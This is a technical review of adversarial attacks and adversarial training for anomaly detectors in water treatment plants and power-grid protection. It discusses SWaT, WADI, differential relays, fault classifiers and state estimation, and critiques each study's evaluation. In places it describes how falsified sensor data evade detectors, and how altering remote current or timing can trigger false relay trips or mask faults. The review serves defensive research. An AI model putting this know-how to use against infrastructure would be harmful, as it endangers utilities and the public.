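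Adversarial training would not stop an attacker who controls the level sensor and reports whatever the forecaster predicts. Only the other sensors could then reveal the attack. The training might also make forecasts less accurate on normal data, forcing the plant to raise its alarm threshold. An autoencoder would also have to be trained to recover the clean record from the perturbed one. If it learned to reproduce the perturbed record instead, it would treat perturbations as normal.

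A classifier trained on labelled attacks fits the standard method directly, although SWaT's 36 attacks give it few kinds to learn from.

Some water papers use "adversarial training" to mean a setup in which a second network learns to tell original readings from reconstructed ones. This setup does not involve searching for perturbations that fool the detector.

### How easily attackers can evade detectors trained on normal data

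Zizzo and colleagues tested a forecaster on SWaT against an attacker who knew the detector completely and had an accurate model of the plant. The attacker could change some channels freely but not others. The researchers counted SWaT's 36 attacks as 34 because two pairs ran back to back.

| Channels monitored | Attacks detected | Of these, hidden by false readings | Average channels falsified | Still hidden from a retrained detector |
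|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sensors | 24 | 23 | 2.87 | 18 |
| 26 sensors, pumps and valves | 29 | 27 | 3.74 | 15 |

The few failures came from sensor noise that the attacker could not predict. Attacks that disturbed many sensors were harder to hide. Hiding an attack that set off alarms on six or more of the 12 monitored sensors required falsifying 5.63 sensors on average, compared with 1.4 for other attacks.

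Old adversarial examples make a poor test of a defence, as the last column shows. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector with the same design and no added protection, and it still caught 5 of the 23 hidden attacks in one case and 12 of the 27 in the other. An adversarially trained detector would probably also catch some old examples just because it had been retrained.

Erba and colleagues tested an autoencoder on WADI and on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors. The table gives recall, the share of attack readings that the detector caught.

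| Attacker | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Controls all sensors, knows the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Controls all sensors, does not know the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Controls one controller's sensors, knows the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Controls one controller's sensors, does not know the detector | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Controls one controller's sensors, replays old normal readings | 0.36 | 0.64 |

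Keeping the detector secret helped on WADI but made no difference on BATADAL. Replaying old readings from one controller's sensors barely worked on WADI, because those readings no longer matched the rest of the plant. Relationships between sensors therefore help a detector, and a defender should preserve them when generating perturbations for training.

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector live on the WADI plant. It caught four of five manipulations of the process when nobody tried to hide them, but none when the researchers falsified the detector's sensor data in real time.

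Both studies let the attacker falsify the data sent to the detector without changing what the controllers received, which makes the attack easier. Zizzo and colleagues describe earlier research in which the same false readings had to both fool the detector and carry out the physical attack through the controller. That attacker found no effective perturbation, even with full knowledge of the detector and of future plant states. A defender should therefore work out where an intruder could enter the network before choosing a perturbation set.

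### Training a second model to spot perturbations

Jia and colleagues placed their attacker between the sensors and the controllers. They attacked a forecaster on both plants with a single signed gradient step, changing sensor readings by 1% or 10% and, in some tests, switching pumps and valves. They tried to cause false alarms on normal records and prevent real alarms on attack records. The table gives the detector's accuracy in per cent.

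| Perturbation | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 71.4 |
| Sensors, 1% | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| Sensors, 10% | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| Sensors, 1%, plus pumps and valves | 51.9 | 33.3 |
| Sensors, 10%, plus pumps and valves | 28.8 | 32.2 |

In the test with the lowest SWaT figure, recall was 0.84, close to the original 0.86, but precision (the share of alarms that were correct) fell from 0.96 to 0.12. Jia and colleagues conclude that the perturbation caused many false alarms. The most attacks went undetected when they changed the sensors by only 1% and also switched pumps and valves, which lowered recall to 0.50.

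The accuracies are also hard to compare with each other, because the precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if the proportion of attack records changed a lot between tests. It may have changed because Jia and colleagues relabelled the records after each perturbation, according to whether the readings were within the plant's acceptable ranges.

SWaT's rule checker at first caught 88% of the perturbed attacks, and accuracy recovered to 86.1%. One rule accounted for 71% of those catches. It requires two dosing pumps to be off within two seconds of a chemical reading falling below 240. Seven of the 23 rules caught nothing. But when the attacker searched for pump and valve settings that satisfied the rules, accuracy fell again to 39.6%. Jia and colleagues did not test whether such an attack could damage the plant.

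They then explored a defence. They left the forecaster unchanged and trained two separate classifiers to tell perturbed records from genuine ones, although their abstract describes this as training the detectors on adversarial samples. The classifiers were a small neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Half of the training and test records were perturbed, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on SWaT, and "all" means that the perturbation included pumps and valves.

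| Trained on | Model | Tested on sensors, 1% | Sensors, 10% | All, 1% | All, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | Neural network | 99 | 99 | 78 | 96 |
| | Random forest | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Sensors, 10% | Neural network | 50 | 99 | 54 | 64 |
| | Random forest | 50 | 99 | 50 | 99 |
| All, 1% | Neural network | 50 | 50 | 100 | 99 |
| | Random forest | 52 | 56 | 100 | 99 |
| All, 10% | Neural network | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
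| | Random forest | 50 | 94 | 98 | 100 |

Both models almost perfectly recognised the perturbations they had trained on, but they often did no better than guessing on others. Training on the smallest perturbation generalised best to larger ones. On WADI, the random forest scored at least 99% in every combination of training and test perturbations, but the neural network fell to 50% on sensor-only perturbations of 1% when its training perturbations had included pumps and valves. Jia and colleagues conclude that such a defence is hard to build without knowing what the attack will look like.

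Even the best results are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would detect a determined attacker. Jia and colleagues generated every perturbation against the forecaster, not against the new classifiers, and tested none smaller than 1%. An attacker who knew about the added classifier could search for perturbations that fool both models. False alarms are also a concern, because nearly all of a real plant's records are genuine. An accuracy of 99% on equal numbers of genuine and perturbed records is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2%, or 1,728 false alarms a day at one decision per second.

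### Adding perturbed attacks to the training data

In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues report that models trained with adversarial samples detected SWaT attacks with 95% accuracy. They trained a neural network and used JSMA, the method that changes a few inputs at a time, to make 112,480 adversarial samples from the attack recordings. They added these to 410,400 normal readings and trained a decision tree, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, on the combined data.

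They tested the models on the original attack recordings, which contain 396,019 normal readings and 53,900 attack readings. The table uses their raw counts and adds a detector that never raises an alarm for comparison.

| Model | Attack readings detected | Share detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0% | 0 | 88.0% |
| Random forest, all results | 0 | 0% | 0 | 88.0% |
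| Decision tree, worst | 46 | 0.1% | 84 | 88.0% |
| Decision tree, best | 31,973 | 59.3% | 65 | 95.1% |
| Gradient boosting, worst | 33,664 | 62.5% | 0 | 95.5% |
| Gradient boosting, best | 34,060 | 63.2% | 0 | 95.6% |

The random forest labelled every reading normal, so it detected no attacks. Gradient boosting did much better and raised no false alarms, but it missed more than a third of the attack readings. The decision tree's detection rate ranged from almost zero to nearly 60%.

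Mustafa and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead on such unbalanced data, and they acknowledge that the random forest missed every attack. But they calculate their other measures with "normal" as the class to find, which creates a similar problem. The random forest gets a precision of 0.88, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.94. With "attack" as the class to find, its recall and F1 are both zero, and the best F1 scores for the other two models fall from 0.97 to about 0.77 for gradient boosting and 0.74 for the decision tree.

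The same choice changes what "false positive rate" means. For gradient boosting, the reported rate of 0.37 is the share of attack readings that the model missed. An operator would expect the term to mean the rate of false alarms, which was zero.

The decision tree's average results are also inconsistent. The average counts are the same as the worst-case counts, with 46 attack readings detected. But the reported average accuracy of 90% and average false positive rate of 0.80 imply that the tree detected about 20% of attack readings, or nearly 11,000.

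#### Training samples from the test attacks

The abstract describes the test data as attack data that the researchers did not use in training. That is true of the original attack readings, but the models did train on altered copies of readings from the same recordings. A model that does well on the test may only be recognising the 36 attacks it saw in training, so the test cannot show how well it would detect a new one.

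Mustafa and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 112,480 readings they perturbed, but that number is a quarter of the 449,919 test readings, rounded up. They may have perturbed a random quarter of the test readings. If so, for about 96% of test readings, the training data contained a perturbed copy of that reading or of one within five seconds of it.

A sounder test would train the model on samples made from, say, 24 attacks and count how many of the other 12 the model caught, keeping back-to-back attacks in the same group.

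#### No attack on the retrained models

Mustafa and colleagues measured whether artificial samples can help a model detect ordinary attacks, which is a form of data augmentation. The test recordings contain the original attacks, with no perturbations designed to fool the decision tree, random forest or gradient boosting, so the 95% is not robust accuracy. The paper's introduction mentions a significant drop in detection when detectors face adversarial samples, but the results tables don't include a test of this.

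Testing the retrained decision trees would require attacks that don't rely on gradients, because a tree's output changes in jumps as a reading crosses a threshold. A tester could use attacks that need only the model's output, or search the trees' thresholds directly.

The study also lacks a control that would show whether JSMA helped. The researchers could have trained the same models on unperturbed attack readings and on randomly perturbed ones, then tested all of them on held-out attacks. Without those comparisons, the improvement over a detector that never raises an alarm could come entirely from the attack information in the samples.

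### Newer studies, and the missing test at a utility

Ayas, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *OptAML*, come closer to testing the method itself. They generated perturbations that obey the physical rules of SWaT and WADI. These perturbations evaded the rule checkers and greatly reduced the accuracy of a neural-network detector. They report that a defence based on adversarial training was more robust to these attacks. This is encouraging because Li and colleagues had already shown, by attacking SWaT's flow meters, that physical constraints alone do not protect a detector. The result deserves more weight if the researchers generated the test attacks against the retrained model and if that model raised few false alarms.

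Other recent studies of water systems demonstrate the threat without testing this defence:

- Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, used FGSM and JSMA against classifiers for a simulated chlorination plant, whose inputs include pump voltages and currents. They left defences to future work.
- *The Dark Side of Digital Twins* (2025) examines attacks on models that forecast water demand, and recommends adversarial training as one of several defences.
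- Petrovic and co-authors trained an autoencoder for water networks with knowledge of the physics and with simulated attack scenarios. They call this "attack-aware training". It exposes the model to more attacks, but that is different from searching for perturbations that fool the model.
- *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests 11 SWaT detectors with contaminated training data, a threat that adversarial training does not address.

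As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of adversarial training on a detector at an operating water utility. The evidence comes from test plants and simulations, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that SWaT and WADI are smaller than industrial plants. A utility has more sensors, changing demand, and equipment that ages or gets replaced, so results from eleven days of SWaT data may not apply there.

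A utility could run a first test without affecting its treatment process. With several months of logs and a set of simulated attacks, engineers could retrain a copy of the detector on perturbed data, attack it offline and count its false alarms on later logs.

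## Power-grid faults, events and relays

Researchers have tested adversarial training more directly on power-grid models than on water-plant detectors. At least one team trained a fault classifier on perturbations regenerated for every batch, then attacked the trained model with five methods. The study closest to working protection equipment, on line differential relays, instead generated adversarial examples once and added them to the training data. It does not make clear whether its final attacks targeted the retrained models.

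### How a differential relay decides to trip

A protective relay monitors one piece of grid equipment and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect it when a fault occurs. A line current differential relay does this in about 25 to 33 milliseconds, or one and a half to two cycles of a 60 Hz supply. It adds the local current i₁ and the remote current i₂, which cancel on a healthy line.

The relay tolerates a larger imbalance when the currents are large. Let r = |i₁| + |i₂|, in kiloamperes. With the settings that Saber and colleagues used, the relay trips when |i₁ + i₂| reaches

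- 0.05 + 0.2r, if r is at most 0.585;
- 0.167 + 0.4(r − 0.585), if r is larger.

The table applies this rule to a line that normally carries 0.2 kiloamperes.

| Situation | i₁ | i₂ as received | Size of i₁ + i₂ | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy line | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | No trip |
| Healthy line, attacker reverses i₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.13 | False trip |
| Fault on the line | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 | Correct trip |
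| Fault, attacker replaces i₂ | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | Missed fault |

Smaller changes can also trip the healthy line. An attacker can report less than 46% of the true remote current or shift its phase by about 38 degrees. At 60 Hz, that shift equals a timing error of 1.8 milliseconds, so an attacker who can disturb the relay's clock doesn't need to alter the current readings. Islam, Ha and colleagues (2025) warn that timing attacks and false data injection can both lead to unnecessary trips and load shedding, which means cutting off customers to keep the grid stable.

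The last row of the table shows a fault-masking attack, which makes the currents look balanced so that the relay does not trip. *Unmasking Covert Intrusions* (Abdelsamie, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate detector for such attacks. *A Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection Method for Transmission Line Differential Relays* (Elgamal, Eladl and colleagues) proposes one that covers both false trips and masked faults.

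The detector that Saber and colleagues study covers only false trips. It runs only when the relay is about to trip, so a masked fault never triggers it, and adversarial training can't change that.

### Hiding false data from the relay's detector

Saber and colleagues simulated a small grid with inverter-based generators and recorded events on one of its lines. They produced 25,560 faults by varying the short circuit's type, position, resistance (0 to 100 ohms) and timing. They produced another 23,040 records by replacing i₂ on a healthy line with random values that made the relay trip. Each record covers four cycles of the three-phase currents at both ends of the line.

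They trained four kinds of neural network to tell faults from false data, using 80% of the records:

- a multilayer perceptron, the simplest of the four and the type that earlier relay research had proposed;
- a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the signal;
- an LSTM, a type of recurrent network;
- a residual network, a deeper design in which some connections skip layers.

All four were accurate on the remaining 20% before any attack. This test was fairly easy because Saber and colleagues shuffled the records before splitting them. Some simulated faults differ only in timing, by a millisecond, so the test set probably contains near-copies of training records.

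Saber and colleagues attacked only the false-data records, repeating FGSM for up to five steps. The attacker could change only the remote current, and an attack counted as a success only if the detector classified the altered record as a fault and the relay still tripped. The table gives the results for the 4,608 false-data records in the test set.

| Network | Attack succeeded | False data still detected |
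|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 97.2% | 0.3% |
| LSTM | 49.8% | 49.9% |
| Convolutional network | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| Residual network | 9.8% | 90.2% |

The perceptron missed 99.74% of the false data in total, the figure the paper emphasises. The extra 2.5 points are probably records that the perceptron classified as faults before the attack, since the attack leaves such records unchanged.

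#### How large the perturbations were

Saber and colleagues set ε to 0.5 as a fraction of the signal's own amplitude, so each step moves every remote value by half of the largest absolute value in the record. The only other limit is that values must stay between the record's smallest and largest. If a record swings between −0.3 and 0.3 kiloamperes, each step moves a reading by 0.15 kiloamperes, and four steps can take it from one end of the range to the other. They describe these perturbations as small, but the usual image budget of 8/255 allows a total change of only about 3% of the range.

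Large changes are realistic here because an attacker who controls the communication link can send any value of i₂, and no human operator inspects the waveform in the 30 milliseconds before a trip. But a search with steps this coarse can miss perturbations that would have fooled the detector, so the residual network's 90.2% may partly reflect a weak attack.

In one of their own checks, raising the limit from 5 steps to 50 increased the attack's success rate against the perceptron by 2.56% and did not change it for the other three networks. This also suggests that the search may have got stuck on those three, since ten times as many steps made no difference. Testing with smaller steps, random restarts and an attack that needs no gradients would show whether the residual network is robust or only masks its gradients.

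### Retraining the relay's detector

To defend each network, Saber and colleagues attacked the false-data records in its training set and kept the successful adversarial examples. They labelled these as false data, added them to the original records and trained the network for ten more epochs. They generated the examples only once, before the retraining.

The amount of new training data depends on how often the attack succeeds. The training set has about 18,400 false-data records. If the attack at ε = 0.5 succeeded as often on these as on the test records, the perceptron gained about 17,900 adversarial examples and the residual network only about 1,800. A stronger search would have improved both the training and the test, particularly for the residual network.

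Saber and colleagues report their final results as confusion matrices, which count how many faults and how many false-data records each network classifies correctly. They conclude from these counts that retraining significantly improved the detection of adversarial false data without reducing accuracy on genuine faults.

How much this proves depends on which attacks the final test used. The paper describes an adversarial test set "generated using the approach described earlier" and gives it the same symbol as the set made against the original networks. The test could have used a fresh attack on each retrained network or reused the old examples, which would be much easier to withstand. In the water-plant study by Zizzo and colleagues, even a detector retrained with no defence caught many of the examples made against the original detector. One-off augmentation gave Rivas and Frank's neural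 network almost no protection against a fresh attack.

Saber and colleagues also left out attacks in which an intruder alters i₂ during a real fault so that the detector mistakes the fault for false data and blocks the trip. Retraining on thousands of new records labelled "false data" could make this easier, because it teaches the network to give that label to a wider range of signals. The paper's accuracy on genuine faults doesn't measure this risk, since nobody had tampered with those records. A fuller defence would perturb the remote current in both classes during training and testing.

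#### Does the detector slow the relay down?

The retrained networks took between 0.755 milliseconds (perceptron) and 1.37 milliseconds (LSTM) to classify a record on an ordinary server processor. This adds 2 to 5% to the 25 to 33 milliseconds the relay already takes. The residual network took 1.04 milliseconds, about 0.3 more than the perceptron, so speed is no reason to prefer the perceptron. Saber and colleagues also ran the retrained perceptron on a real-time grid simulator, where it detected an adversarial attack and raised an alarm in under 2 milliseconds.

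Waiting for data could take longer than the computation. Each record ends two cycles, or 33 milliseconds, after the event begins. A relay that is ready to trip after 25 milliseconds would have to wait another 8 for a complete record, unless the network can work with a shorter one. The simulation also left out lost packets, communication delays and synchronisation errors between the two ends of the line. Saber and colleagues note that synchronisation errors can cause false trips even without an attack.

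### Earlier work on events and power quality

The same defence appeared in grid research several years earlier. Niazazari and Livani (2019), in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, studied a convolutional network that classifies disturbances by cause. They simulated 1,344 events on a small transmission grid with nine buses: 576 cases of switching on a line, 192 of switching on a capacitor bank and 576 faults. Three recorders measured the voltage for two cycles, giving the network 2,040 values per event. It classified 99.5% of the test events correctly.

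The attacker knew nothing about the target network but trained a substitute network on 150 events it had collected. FGSM examples made against the substitute fooled the target network 76% of the time at ε = 0.07, with voltages scaled from 0 to 1. The attack worked much better when the attacker could alter data from all three recorders than from only one or two.

Niazazari and Livani also report success rates below 5% for attacks limited in ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, largely because they used a similar range of ε for every norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.07 lets the attacker change all 2,040 values by 0.07, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 3.2. An ℓ2 budget of 0.07 allows a change of only about 0.0015 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, so the low success rates are weak evidence that the network resists ℓ2 attacks.

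Niazazari and Livani defended the network by retraining it on the 940 training events plus one adversarial example made from each, 1,880 in total. Examples from the substitute model then fooled it only about 5% of the time, even at ε = 0.3. This is good evidence that the defence works against an outsider who uses that method. It doesn't show that the network would resist a direct attack, because the test used only single-step examples from another model. FGSM training had left Mądry and colleagues' image classifier defenceless against PGD. Niazazari and Livani also don't report the retrained network's accuracy on clean events, so any loss of accuracy from retraining is unknown.

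Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, study networks that recognise disturbances in the power supply, such as voltage dips and impulses. They argue that several popular image attacks suit these signals badly, because the signals have no fixed range, which makes it hard to choose an ℓ∞ budget, and because changing a few values a lot leaves obvious spikes. They therefore measure perturbations in ℓ2 and search for the smallest one that changes a signal's predicted label.

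Tian and colleagues' second attack is more worrying in practice because it computes a single "universal" perturbation in advance that changes the label of most signals. An attacker can add it to live measurements without further calculation, which removes the time pressure that would otherwise make grid attacks hard. These universal perturbations also transferred to unknown networks more often than perturbations made for one signal. The researchers report that adversarial training improved robustness. To cover this threat, a defender can include universal perturbations in the final test, since they need no access to the live signal.

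### Fault classifiers and training in a loop

In *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids* (2022), Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues attacked neural networks that identify a fault's type and zone. They simulated 11 types of short circuit in four zones of a standard 13-node test network. Their undefended classifier correctly identified the zone 71% of the time and the type 46% of the time.

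At ε = 0.04, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, cut zone accuracy to 16% and type accuracy to about 5%. Random noise had much less effect. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer were usually weaker. For example, BIM cut zone accuracy only to about 27% when it aimed for a particular wrong zone.

The paper reports that BIM degraded accuracy by 345% for zones and 756% for types, dividing the lost accuracy by the accuracy that remained. As a share of the original accuracy, the losses were 78% and 88%, so the gap between the two tasks is smaller than the paper's percentages suggest. Ardito and colleagues did not test any defence.

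In *FaultGuard*, Efatinasab, Marchiori and colleagues (2024) used a public dataset from the same group to build and defend a better classifier. Their recurrent network was 95.8% accurate on fault zones and 60.4% on fault types. For every training batch, they generated new FGSM and BIM examples against the current model at ε = 0.2 and trained on both these and the clean data. This is adversarial training in the full sense because the examples are regenerated as the model changes.

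They then tested the classifiers with white-box attacks, including three they had not used in training: PGD, FGSM with a random start, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 0.05.

| Task | Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM, random start | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
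| Fault zone | Ordinary | 95.8 | 45.1 | 70.1 | 42.3 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| | Adversarial | 96.5 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Fault type | Ordinary | 60.4 | 18.0 | 20.8 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| | Adversarial | 61.8 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 44.4 |

These are the strongest results for a grid fault classifier among the studies here. Accuracy in identifying the fault zone under PGD attack rose from 38% to 93%, and clean accuracy did not fall. The result for fault types is less useful to an operator because even on unperturbed inputs, the model is wrong about 40% of the time.

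Three digits are too precise for the figures in the table, because the test set probably held only 144 records. Every figure matches a whole number of correct answers out of 144. If so, the rise in clean zone accuracy comes from a single record, and the true accuracy under PGD could plausibly be about four points higher or lower than 93%. The test budget in the table is also only a quarter of the training budget. Efatinasab and colleagues also plot results for larger budgets, which a grid operator would need to assess the risk from a stronger attacker.

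Some of the gradients may be misleading. On the ordinary zone classifier, the iterative BIM attack left accuracy at 70%, while a single FGSM step cut it to 45%. This is a sign of gradient masking, although a badly configured attack could also cause it. The network's last layer squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1, which flattens the gradient when the model is confident. The two attacks with a random start were the most effective, which fits this explanation because they don't begin where the gradient may have vanished. A gradient-free attack on the defended model would show whether its 93% accuracy reflects real robustness.

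Regenerating the examples increased training time from 1.3 to 95 minutes for zones and from 1.2 to 79 minutes for types. That is around 70 times as long, but still short enough to repeat training whenever the grid changes.

#### The anomaly detector in front

FaultGuard also puts a second network in front of the classifier to discard suspicious inputs. This network is the discriminator from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial data and the discriminator learns to tell it from real data. Efatinasab and colleagues also trained the discriminator on FGSM and BIM examples, and it then detected FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks almost perfectly.

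The detector's weak point was the Carlini–Wagner attack. On examples aimed at the zone classifier, its accuracy was 23% before the extra training and 11% after. Adding Carlini–Wagner examples to the training set did not help. The adversarially trained classifier was still 95% accurate under this attack, so the protection came from the classifier rather than the detector. Nobody tested an adaptive attack that tries to fool both networks at once.

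Efatinasab and colleagues suggest waiting for two consecutive batches of data before notifying the operator, and calculate that this raises accuracy on fault types from 60.4% to 84.3%. The calculation is 1 − (1 − 0.604)², the chance that at least one of two independent predictions is right. But if the two predictions differ, the operator would not know which one to believe. Successive windows of data also overlap by half, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. An attack makes independence even less likely, because an intruder can disturb both windows in the same way.

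### Transformer protection

Large power transformers also have differential relays, which compare the currents on the two sides of the transformer after allowing for the change in voltage. *Towards a more secure reconstruction-based anomaly detection model* (2024), from the University of Toronto and the research institute of the utility Hydro-Québec, studies an autoencoder that checks whether a transformer relay has tripped because of a real fault. The autoencoder learns only from genuine faults and treats any record it reproduces badly as an attack.

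Erba and colleagues had argued that adversarial training does not apply to detectors that never see attack data. The transformer study gets around this in three steps:

1. Start from a random sequence of readings, which the autoencoder reproduces badly.
2. Change the sequence step by step to lower the reproduction error, until the autoencoder accepts it as a genuine fault.
3. Train the autoencoder to give a deliberately wrong output for this sequence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the target for each reading is the end of the scale farther from it, so a reading of 0.3 gets a target of −1.

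After the third step, similar sequences produce a large error and set off the alarm. The researchers simulated 62,208 faults at a power plant with four generators and tried the method on four types of autoencoder. They made 500 adversarial sequences, using half for training and half for testing. The original models detected none of them, and the retrained models detected all.

After retraining, a convolutional autoencoder kept 100% precision and recall on the unperturbed test data. The simplest autoencoder, which has only linear units, did much worse on the same data when the training sequences came from PGD or DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. Models trained on sequences from JSMA, which changes one reading at a time, detected sequences from all three attacks, but linear and LSTM models trained on PGD sequences did not reliably detect those from JSMA.

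The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers generated all 500 sequences before retraining, so they targeted the old models. The sequences also started as random noise, and the procedure includes no check that they would trip the relay. A model could learn to recognise the leftover noise and still miss a disguised version of a real false-data attack. A much better test would start from the study's own simulated attacks on the relay and attack each model again after retraining.

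### Comparing the defences

The four studies with the most detail on their defences differ most in how they generated the training and test attacks.

| Study | Data | Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Loop or one-off | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niazazari and Livani | 1,344 simulated grid events | FGSM | FGSM, transferred from a substitute model | One-off | About 5% misclassified at ε = 0.3 |
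| Efatinasab and colleagues | Simulated faults on a 13-node network | FGSM and BIM, ε = 0.2 | Five white-box attacks, ε = 0.05 | Loop | At least 93.0% accuracy on zones and 44.4% on types |
| *Towards a more secure reconstruction-based anomaly detection model* | 62,208 simulated transformer faults | PGD, DeepFool or JSMA from random sequences | Held-out sequences made against the old models | One-off | All sequences from the training attack detected |
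| Saber and colleagues | 25,560 simulated faults and 23,040 false-data records | Repeated FGSM on the remote current | Same method, possibly the old examples | One-off | Better detection, with accuracy on faults preserved |

The studies can't be ranked by their results, because they use different tasks, budgets and scales. Efatinasab and colleagues come closest to the procedure that works for images, and theirs is the only one of the four studies whose description suggests white-box attacks on the defended model. But Saber and colleagues consider a more realistic attacker, who can alter only the remote readings and must still make the relay trip. An obvious next experiment would combine the two approaches by regenerating attacks on the remote current for every batch, then testing the finished relay detector against small-step PGD and a gradient-free search. The relay dataset is public, and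 the networks are small enough that this would take little compute.

### Missing data is a different problem

Grid models also have to handle broken sensors and lost messages, and a model that handles these well may still be easy to attack. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such failures with no attacker present. They simulated 9,023 faults on a 90-kilovolt grid with eight relays. One small neural network identified the type of fault and another estimated its position along the line.

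| Condition | F1 score for fault type | Average position error (% of line length) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| All current readings missing | 0.99 | 13.4 |
| All voltage readings missing | 0.99 | 20.6 |
| One of the three phases missing | 0.85–0.87 | about 9.8 |
| Sampling rate cut from 6,400 to 400 Hz | 0.985 | 8.2 |
| Sampling rate cut to 100 Hz | 0.894 | 14.7 |

Gaps of up to 20 milliseconds in all the readings made almost no difference to either task. The fault-type model could lose half its channels without getting worse, because currents and voltages carry much of the same information about the type of fault. Losing a single phase did more harm, since the model compares the phases.

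The first three rows don't establish general robustness, because a missing channel, like random noise, doesn't push the model towards any particular mistake as an adversarial perturbation does. A utility therefore can't use a dropout test as evidence of resistance to attack.

Adversarial training doesn't replace the dropout test either. A missing phase changes a third of the readings completely, far more than a perturbation budget of 5% or 20% per reading allows. Engineers can prepare a model for this by blanking out whole phases or relays in some of the training records.

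An intruder can cause the same failure deliberately by blocking one phase's readings. In these simulations, that lowered the F1 score from 0.99 to about 0.86, and it requires no knowledge of the model and no search for a perturbation. A missing phase is easy to notice, so a simple check in front of the classifier can warn the operator that the classifier's answer is less reliable, or switch to a model trained without that phase.

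## Grid state estimation, consumption data and voltage control

State estimation gives a control centre a continuous picture of the whole grid, whereas relay and fault models assess one event at a time. It estimates the voltage at each bus as a magnitude and an angle. The angle measures how far the voltage wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a reference bus. Power flows along a line mainly because the angles at its two ends differ, so power flow measurements also carry information about angles.

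Redundant readings let the estimator correct errors. Suppose lines join three buses in a triangle, and the flow on each line, in suitable units, equals the angle difference between its ends. The meters read flows of 0.30 from bus 1 to bus 2, 0.20 from bus 2 to bus 3, and 0.53 from bus 1 to bus 3. The third flow should equal the sum of the other two, so the readings disagree by 0.03. If the meters are equally accurate, least squares adjusts each reading by 0.01, to 0.31, 0.21 and 0.52. If the angle at bus 1 is set to zero, the angles are −0.31 at bus 2 and −0.52 at bus 3.

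False data can pass the residual test here, as in the earlier two-meter example. Adding 0.1 to the first and third readings shifts both estimated angles by 0.1 but leaves the disagreement at 0.03.

### Adversarial training for a false-data detector

Learned detectors look for false data that pass the residual test. In *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) built a detector for a simulated 118-bus grid with 186 power-flow readings and 117 unknown angles. An attacker who knows the grid's equations and controls more than 186 − 117 = 69 readings can always find false data that pass the test. The attacker in their study controlled 75 to 90 readings.

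The detector was 98.9% accurate before the attacks. The attacker knew the model completely. It followed the model's gradient step by step, changing only the readings it controlled and keeping every step consistent with the balance equations. The search stopped when the detector accepted the record or the number of steps reached a limit, but the total size of the perturbation was not limited.

For adversarial training, Li and colleagues generated new examples against the current model for every batch, subject to the same balance equations, and added them to the original data. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector caught, with ranges covering three step sizes.

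| Readings the attacker controls | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9–3.9 | 5.9–15.0 |
| 80 | 10.9–18.9 | 43.1–47.2 |
| 85 | 3.9–7.0 | 61.0–63.9 |
| 90 | 3.9–12.9 | 62.2–69.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training cannot deal with these attacks effectively. Their results support a milder conclusion, since it helped a lot in three of the four cases and only a little in the other. Overall accuracy was 96.5%. Training took about 650 seconds instead of 10. They consider this impractical for large systems, but eleven minutes of offline training is not long for a grid of this size.

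The detection rates are hard to interpret because the perturbation had no size limit. The attacker could always cancel the false data and restore the true record, which the detector should accept. A detection rate of 60% therefore means only that the search for a perturbation often failed to find one that evaded detection.

Cancelling the false data also removes the harm, so a better test would measure how much false data an attacker can hide. In the case with 90 readings and the largest steps, the ℓ2 length of the false data in successful attacks rose about eightfold, from 178 before adversarial training to 1,496 after it. Checking each line's capacity might catch some of the attacks that still worked, and a defender should include those capacity limits in the perturbation set.

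### Random padding and the missing adaptive attack

Li and colleagues also trained a second network to tell adversarial examples from other false data, but the training did not converge. Both kinds of data satisfy the same balance equations, so the network had little to distinguish them by.

They proposed random input padding instead. The defender adds a fixed number of zeros to each record and randomly chooses how many go before the readings and how many after. With four zeros, the 186 readings can sit in five positions. The defender trains the detector on padded records and, once it is in use, draws a new position for each record. If a perturbation works in only one position, the detector should catch it 80% of the time.

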